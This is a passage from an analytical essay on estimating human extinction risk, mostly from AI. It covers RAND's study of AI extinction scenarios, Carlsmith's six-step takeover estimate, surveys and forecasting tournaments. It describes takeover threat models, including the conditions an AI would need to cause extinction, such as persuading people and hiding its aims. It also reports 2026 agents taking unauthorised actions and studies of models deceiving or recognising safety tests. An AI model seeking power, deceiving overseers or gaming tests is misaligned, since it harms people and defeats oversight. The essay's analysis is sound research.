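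The warning has since gained support, but much of that support comes from the same people or relies on their analysis. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes John Glass, one of the 38, who told *Nature* in 2025 that almost everyone agreed with the judgement in that title. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, a project the policy institute began in 2025, observes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict.

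RAND followed this in 2026 with a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the strategy recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, and takes the scientists' assessment as its starting point, so it adds no independent evidence of how large the risk is. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), also from RAND, estimates that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

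## Artificial intelligence: extinction scenarios and step-by-step estimates

An AI system might use an engineered pathogen to kill everyone, so some of the uncertainties about pandemics also apply to estimates for AI. Those estimates also depend on whether people will build systems that would try to kill everyone, and whether anyone could stop those systems. Some researchers have asked whether an AI could physically kill every human. Others list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities.

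### Whether AI could kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND examined whether AI could physically cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. They counted only the complete loss of the species as extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that disproving this hypothesis would mean AI might pose a real risk of extinction.

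They considered three means: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Their conclusion is consistent with the simulations of nuclear war, though those cover far fewer weapons. The comparison with the asteroid is only moderately reassuring, since researchers disagree about whether humans would survive an impact of that size.

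The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. The death rate would have to reach 99.99994% to leave fewer than 5,000 of today's 8.2 billion people. The main obstacle for an AI would be reaching the communities that isolated themselves. According to The Sociable, RAND's report leaves the likelihood of this scenario undetermined but doesn't rule it out.

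The team thinks ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, but someone would have to produce them on an enormous industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

Vermeer says that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

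- It has the goal of causing extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing.
- It can keep operating after society collapses, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

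The original hypothesis therefore failed in its strictest form, since two of the three scenarios could in principle end the species. The study supports the weaker claim that extinction is implausible unless something intends it and overcomes severe constraints. This is useful evidence against scenarios in which a malfunction easily kills everyone, but it doesn't give a probability of extinction. Nobody can get one by assigning 10% to each condition and multiplying to reach 1 in 10,000, because the conditions would tend to occur together. For example, an AI that could run factories and power stations without people would probably also be good at persuading them.

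A list of three methods may also be incomplete, and a system more capable than its designers might find a fourth. As with the collider safety reports, that possibility justifies leaving some probability for unknown methods but doesn't determine how much.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution because he thinks people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He favours research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, controls on potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. His view on a halt depends on how he values AI's benefits, which the team's analysis of extinction scenarios didn't measure.

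### An AI that already had control

Critics of the RAND study reply that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about 9 million. The critics argue that once an AI held power, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

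This changes which of the four conditions matter. A system that governed openly would no longer need to hide its plans, and it could search for isolated communities over decades. It might not need to aim for extinction either. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists indifference to the food, water, air and climate people depend on as one way AI systems could destroy humanity. Vermeer's claim that extinction requires intent is therefore much stronger for an AI that people can still resist than for one that already runs the world.

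The AI would still need to keep machines and power supplies working without human labour, though it would have more time to arrange this. The Dutch example shows only how a takeover might begin. Germany already had an army in the country, and the occupation ended five years later. An AI would have to gain comparable physical power and hold it permanently.

To see how much the reply matters, divide the risk according to whether a takeover comes first:

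P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction given no takeover)

The RAND analysis mainly concerns the last factor. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has a 5% chance and would lead to extinction one time in five, while the chance of extinction without a takeover is 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1%, and direct attacks contribute less than a thousandth of it. Even if the RAND team is right about how hard it would be to kill everyone, the total would hardly change. But the critics give no reason in their reply to put the chance of a takeover at 5%. If that chance is one in a million, the same formula gives a very small total.

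Because there is no deadline, the period an estimate covers also matters a great deal. If an AI took control in 2060, and humans then had a 10% chance of dying out in each century, the chance of extinction would be about 4% by 2100 and 65% over a thousand years. The reply therefore gives more support to a high estimate of existential catastrophe, which counts permanent loss of control even if humans survive, than to a high estimate of extinction this century.

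### Carlsmith's six steps

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, Carlsmith estimated the chance that such a takeover would occur and be an existential catastrophe. He broke the argument into six steps and gave each one a probability of happening by 2070, assuming the previous steps had happened.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
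| People can affordably build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
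| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith's reasons for doubting each step explain his numbers better than the totals do. His number for the first step is his forecast of AI progress. On incentives, he thought collections of specialised programs might do most useful work without any system that plans. He was least sure how to judge the third step. Testing, regulation and fear of liability should discourage developers from using a dangerous system, but a system might conceal its aims, or competition might lead people to use it anyway.

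A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first, and gave a 35% chance that the damage would never reach that level, partly because people might learn from these "warning shots". He saw a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power, so he put the fifth step at 40%. The last step leaves a 5% chance that a future run by such systems would still be good.

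None of the six steps is extinction. Carlsmith mentions extinction as one way AI systems might remove human power, but he also says they could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. An extinction estimate based on his figures needs another factor, the probability that a permanent takeover ends in extinction. If that probability were 50%, the risk of extinction by 2070 would be 2.7%, and if it were 10%, the risk would be 0.54%.

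In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Fairly modest changes to the steps could produce that increase. For example, raising both 40% figures to 57% doubles the product to 10.4%. The original 5% is still useful as a worked example, but it is wrong to cite it as his current view.

### Objections to multiplying the steps

A long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. People tend to be reluctant to call a step nearly certain, and each underestimate lowers the product of the probabilities. If an argument has ten steps, each with a true probability of 99%, its conclusion is about 90% likely. A cautious person who gives each step 90% would put the conclusion at about 35%.

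Carlsmith acknowledged this danger and tried a version with three steps. He gave a 65% chance that the systems would be feasible, 35% that making them safe would be difficult, and 20% that a catastrophe would follow, which multiply to 4.6%, nearly the same as before. He also reversed the argument, estimating the chance that things would go well at each stage, and adjusted the figures to agree. The agreement isn't strong evidence that his estimate is free of the bias, because he was already used to the six-step version. Some events do require many things to happen, and he pointed out that a short argument can hide requirements that a long one makes visible.

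Another problem is that the steps may depend on a common cause. Multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps are true, and this is hard to imagine properly. Take four steps that each have a 40% chance overall. Multiplying gives 0.4^4, or 2.6%. But suppose that everything depends on how hard AI is to control. If control is hard, which has a 50% chance, each step is 70% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. The true probability of all four is

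0.5 × 0.7^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 = 12%

That is nearly five times the naive product, although every step still has the same 40% chance when considered alone.

Dependence can also lower the result. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments might cooperate in ways that now look impossible. Carlsmith describes how accidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. An estimate of the fifth step that ignored this response would be too high. Carlsmith thought it possible, but far from certain, that the world would act in time after such damage.

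A single sequence of steps also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Catastrophe could follow even if one of the six steps were false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than for profit. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his steps. He left out disasters in which particular people gain too much power through AI. If there were three independent routes with a 5% chance each, the total risk would be about 14%.

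The inputs are also imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. If someone gave 50% weight to the 5% estimate and 25% each to the 1% and 40% estimates, their average would be about 13%. A central estimate can therefore be lower than the risk someone should act on, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

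Even an accurate average doesn't show how much the risk depends on how AI turns out to work. One person might think the risk is 5% in every case. Another might think there is a 1 in 20 chance that catastrophe is almost certain, and otherwise practically no risk. Both would report 5%, but the second has far more to gain from research that could reveal which situation we are in. It helps to publish the range and its causes along with the average.

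The objections to Carlsmith's method mostly suggest that 5% was too low given his other beliefs, but he also had two doubts about whether those beliefs were too pessimistic. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it. There is no obvious way to correct for either problem. Surveys of AI researchers draw on more people, but they can't remove the second problem if worried researchers are more likely to answer.

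### What the 2026 incidents change

Evidence about AI systems can replace some of the guesswork. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Such incidents are much more relevant to some of Carlsmith's steps than to others.

They are most relevant to the third step, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones. Let S stand for that step, given that the first two are true, and E for the incidents. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of S:

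P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / [P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given not S) × P(not S)]

Carlsmith's starting value for S was 40%. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if safe systems are much harder to build, and a 50% chance if they aren't. Then

P(S given E) = 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 55%

Replacing 40% with 55% in the six-step calculation raises the product from 5.1% to 7.0%. The table varies the invented probability that the incidents would occur if S is false.

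| Chance of incidents if S is true | Chance of incidents if S is false | New probability of S | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 43% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 86% | 11.0% |

The last row would be hard to defend. Agents can exceed their authority because someone configured a test badly or gave careless instructions, and both could easily happen even if safe systems were only slightly harder to build than unsafe ones. An agent may also overstep to finish its task without seeking power. The incidents are still some evidence, unless they would be just as likely if developers could easily keep agents within bounds.

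The estimate for the fifth step, that a failure grows until humanity permanently loses power, hardly changes. This step depends on whether governments, companies and billions of people could regain control from systems much more capable than the agents of 2026, which people could still stop. A computer intrusion is irrelevant to the sixth step, which concerns the value of a future run by AI. If the other five factors stay the same, evidence about the third step can raise the product to at most 12.8%, the result of setting that step to 100%.

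The estimate for the fourth step could rise or fall. The incidents make harmful failures in use more plausible, but they are also warnings of the kind Carlsmith hoped people would learn from. If developers respond with effective safeguards, a trillion-dollar failure becomes less likely.

Progress in AI since 2021 is separate evidence about feasibility and incentives. Treating the first two steps as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 9.9%. Adding the middle row of the table raises this to 13.5%. Both figures are still estimates of existential catastrophe, and both depend on the 40% for the fifth step, the step with the least evidence.

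### Experiments on AI systems

Laboratory studies give more systematic evidence than incidents, but they have been hard to interpret. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might help a system escape human control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results were likely to apply outside the laboratory.

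The reviewers rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the direction and quality of the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, with seven assessments, but it was unclear whether the systems were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns under artificial prompts. Two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers without help had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against AI systems having situational awareness, which includes knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, but that result depended heavily on how strictly the reviewers scored the studies.

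No study scored highly on whether its findings apply in ordinary use. The 2026 incidents partly fill this gap because they involved real systems, but there are too few to estimate how often agents misbehave. Uuk and colleagues covered systems only up to mid-2025, a generation behind the most capable ones. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably made striking results more likely to be included. A fully realistic experiment on the most dangerous abilities might be too risky to run.

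The review can't supply the missing factors in Carlsmith's calculation because Uuk and colleagues rated the properties one at a time and didn't model how they would combine. They do relay a useful distinction between three degrees of loss of control: minor deviations that people can easily stop, severe harm that people can still stop, and severe harm that they can't. Evidence of minor deviations supports the claim that control is imperfect, but a permanent takeover would be a far more extreme failure.

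*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing evidence that AI systems have abilities that undermine control and use them in certain scenarios, but judges current abilities insufficient for a full loss of control. It also notes that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, which would require no deception by the AI.

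*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review, drawing on over 100 experts and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reports early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, and wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. It treats the likelihood as uncertain and the potential severity as extreme. This is a good reason to study the risk, but it doesn't show whether the probability is 1% or 20%.

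Bengio and colleagues also warn that safety tests have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of being dangerous, and a safe system passes a test 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 12%. If a dangerous system recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 38%, so it is weak evidence of safety.

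This creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is especially severe for extinction because conclusive data might come only from the catastrophe itself. Evidence about the earlier steps can come sooner, so it makes sense to decide in advance which findings would raise or lower each step's probability.

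### Quantitative models of AI risk

Engineers have long multiplied the steps of possible accidents. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 divided nuclear accidents into component failures and human errors, estimated the probability of each and combined them. Specialists are now adapting such methods to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the field as "still in its infancy". Their own method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, estimates risk as

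Risk = how often a sequence of events begins × chance that it runs to completion × resulting harm

To make a step-by-step estimate, analysts first choose scenarios and divide them into measurable parts. Then they estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as test scores, and ask experts how changes in those indicators would affect each part. Finally, they combine the results.

The experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them, producing a distribution of possible harm. This partly answers the complaint about Carlsmith's single values, but the distribution is only as reliable as the experts' ranges and the assumed links between the steps.

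Murray and colleagues have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, measuring damage in dollars. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), estimates damage from the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the cost of a successful attack. If 200 groups each make ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage would rise to $400 million a year.

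Investigators can check such a forecast against actual losses, and a large mismatch would show that some part of the model is wrong. Murray and colleagues say there are few data on harm directly linked to AI, even for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They designed the method to cover loss of control as well, but haven't yet tested it as thoroughly for that. A model of dollar losses also can't be extended to extinction just by assuming larger losses, because a takeover would involve different events from a theft or a power cut.

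In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on the state of the art, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for state-of-the-art methods. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts and focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and parts of the loss-of-control problem. They report that most work on catastrophic AI risk still describes scenarios without giving their probabilities. Methods like those used for nuclear reactors assume that analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is difficult for a system that can do many things in many settings.

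A Bayesian network, a diagram of events with probabilities for how each depends on others, might improve on simple multiplication. It can represent common causes, which simple multiplication ignores, and use new evidence about one event to update the probabilities of the others. Analysts could enter an incident like those of 2026 and see how much the estimate of a takeover changes. But they would still need probabilities for events that have never happened, including the step from a damaging failure to a permanent loss of human power, and for now those would have to come from expert judgement.

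## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Expert judgement about extinction comes either from one person who has studied every hazard or from many people who answer the same question. Averaging many answers cancels some individual mistakes but not those that most participants share, and the result depends on who agrees to take part.

### Toby Ord's table

Ord's table in *The Precipice* is the best-known set of estimates by a single author. It gives the probability of an existential catastrophe over the hundred years to 2120. These are its main entries:

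| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen technological risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other technological risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Very large volcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All hazards | 1 in 6 |

Ord's figures account for the precautions he expected people to take. He warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Applying that margin to AI alone puts the total anywhere from about 12% to 36%, so his total of 1 in 6 depends mostly on his estimate for AI. He gives unforeseen risks the same probability as engineered pandemics, although nobody can describe a mechanism for them.

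In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice* and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he described some developments that raised the risk and others that lowered it.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, were asked the same questions and paid to answer them well. An account of the AI results by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

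People applied to join as experts, and two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, while a third settled disagreements. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

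The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Participants who commented on the announcement gave some practical reasons. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waiting more than a week for a reply, and working with a dozen people who mostly had anonymous usernames. Another thought written comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions. The groups may therefore have failed to agree because of the format as well as stubbornness.

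Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which extinction risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Experts willing to spend months debating extinction risk with strangers may be unusually worried about it. The superforecasters could be unusually unworried, because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

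### Ratios between hazards

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The first two columns of figures are group medians. The expert figures come from specialists in the relevant hazard, except in the last row.

| Hazard | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
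|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, eruptions and other non-human causes | 0.0043% | – | – | 0.01% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 6 | 16.7% |

Apart from engineered pathogens, the experts' figures are consistently six to eight times the superforecasters'. A constant factor cancels when one hazard is divided by another, so the two groups should agree better about how the hazards compare:

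| Ratio | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to nuclear war | 5.1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| Nuclear war to natural pathogens | 41 | 55 | 10 |
| AI to natural pathogens | 210 | 300 | 1,000 |
| AI to engineered pathogens | 38 | 3 | 3 |
| Engineered to natural pathogens | 5.6 | 100 | 330 |

In the first three rows, the two groups' ratios are within about 40% of each other. Both groups put the extinction risk from AI at roughly five times the risk from nuclear war. They disagree on the ratios that involve engineered pathogens. The organisers asked about pathogens only in one survey after the tournament, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, so the teams had not debated those answers.

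According to the announcement, participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological risks and nuclear war. This may help explain why the ratios agree. Some people may use larger numbers for any unlikely catastrophe, and dividing one of their estimates by another cancels the effect of that habit. An error that affects only one hazard, such as a false belief about how fast AI will improve, would still distort the ratio.

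Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on how the risk from nuclear war compares with that from natural hazards, but not on how AI compares with nuclear war. Ord puts nuclear war at 10 times the natural risk and the superforecasters put it at 17 times, but Ord puts AI at 100 times the risk of nuclear war and the superforecasters put it at 5 times. Hadshar says they agree on a ratio of about ten in both comparisons, but the figures support this only for nuclear war and natural hazards. Part of the gap on AI arises because Ord's figure covers existential catastrophe and the tournament's covers only extinction.

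The superforecasters' best-known figure is their 1% median for all causes, but their medians for separate hazards add up to only about 0.47%. Although the organisers asked for the total separately and medians need not add up, more than half of the 1% has no named cause.

### Where the groups disagree about AI

Participants in the tournament also forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Dividing the extinction forecast by this one gives a rough probability that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

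| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction given an AI catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |

Nearly all of the groups' disagreement about AI was over whether a catastrophe would happen, while their disagreement about engineered pandemics was mainly over how deadly one would be. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, about twice that of an AI catastrophe, but gave one less than a 2% chance of causing human extinction if it happened. They therefore considered nuclear war the most likely cause of a catastrophe and AI the most likely cause of extinction.

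Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the AI experts' extinction forecasts ran from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a probability of at least 1%.

Some of the gap comes from different expectations about the technology. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Since most of the gap remained when both groups assumed the same technology, they must also disagree about what such systems would do or whether people could control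 them.

These answers suggest a simple way to update the superforecasters' figure. If an AI of this kind by 2070 would carry a 1% extinction risk, an overall risk of 0.225% implies at most a 22.5% chance that one arrives by then. Someone who now considers its arrival nearly certain, but otherwise trusts the superforecasters, should use about 1%. (This treats the medians as one person's beliefs, which they are not.)

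Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters did not dismiss the subject. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the hazards, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters cannot wait until 2100 to be paid for accuracy, and a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Participants scored best when their predictions of others' forecasts were closest.

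Participants can be scored on how well they predict each other's forecasts. Suppose a participant studies the evidence and settles on 0.1%. If she expects other careful people to reach the same answer, 0.1% is also her best prediction of their forecasts, so the scoring gives her a reason to study the evidence carefully. Researchers have tested this method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where its forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

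The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts. If reciprocal scores measured accuracy about the distant future, these would be the best figures from the tournament, and the gap between the two groups would shrink from a factor of eight to less than three.

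The superforecasters' higher scores might only reflect familiarity with their colleagues. They outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while both groups predicted the experts' answers equally well. Five experts are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method assumes both that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another's estimates. The first assumption is doubtful because there is little evidence about AI to study. The second became doubtful once the institute published its results, because anyone in a future tournament can start from the old medians and adjust them slightly. Estimates could then converge even if no one had learned anything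 about the risk.

### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

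The two groups did differ on AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
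| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The four outcomes share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. The experts gave a single surprise of this kind about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would raise that ratio to 65. The results are a reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI, but they have less bearing on extinction, because much of the gap between the two groups remained when both assumed advanced AI by 2070.

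The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts seem to have expected faster technological progress in general, which would explain both results.

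Accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with forecasts of long-term risk, so we can't dismiss either the high or the low extinction estimates as the work of worse forecasters. A more informative set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

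### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than tournaments but require much less of each participant. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

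This wording combines two outcomes and sets no deadline, so the result is not an estimate of extinction this century. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Another version asked about the same outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause them, so its probability can't be higher, yet the median was higher, at 10%. Different respondents saw the two versions, so none of them had two answers to compare.

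AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

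The median doubled between the two surveys, while the mean rose by about an eighth. People answer such questions in round numbers, and 10% is the next common answer after 5%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if that share had been two percentage points smaller. Concern has grown, but by less than the doubling suggests.

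The wording of a question can greatly change the answer, even when the question is much easier than one about extinction risk. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

Low response rates can lead to large errors. The mean for everyone invited would be about 6% if the 90% who didn't reply would have averaged 5%, and about 24% if they would have averaged 25%. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias by age or region less likely, but it doesn't show whether worried people were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate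 the method because of misunderstandings.

Who takes part in a survey can affect its result more than any other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked almost the same question of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The question differed slightly and was asked more than two years later, but most of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

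People at the leading AI companies are hard to survey. They are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, because their employers publish less than they used to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade Research, which published the interviews, admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

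Other surveys measure attitudes instead of probability estimates. In Field's 2025 survey, 111 experts replied, about 10% of those he contacted. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because someone can think that 50% is far too high an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and that a 1% risk is still worth worrying about. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which over half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People with very different estimates of extinction risk could share that policy preference.

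Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, since 63% of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation between knowing that term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came through a fellowship on the subject.

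### The 2026 Delphi study

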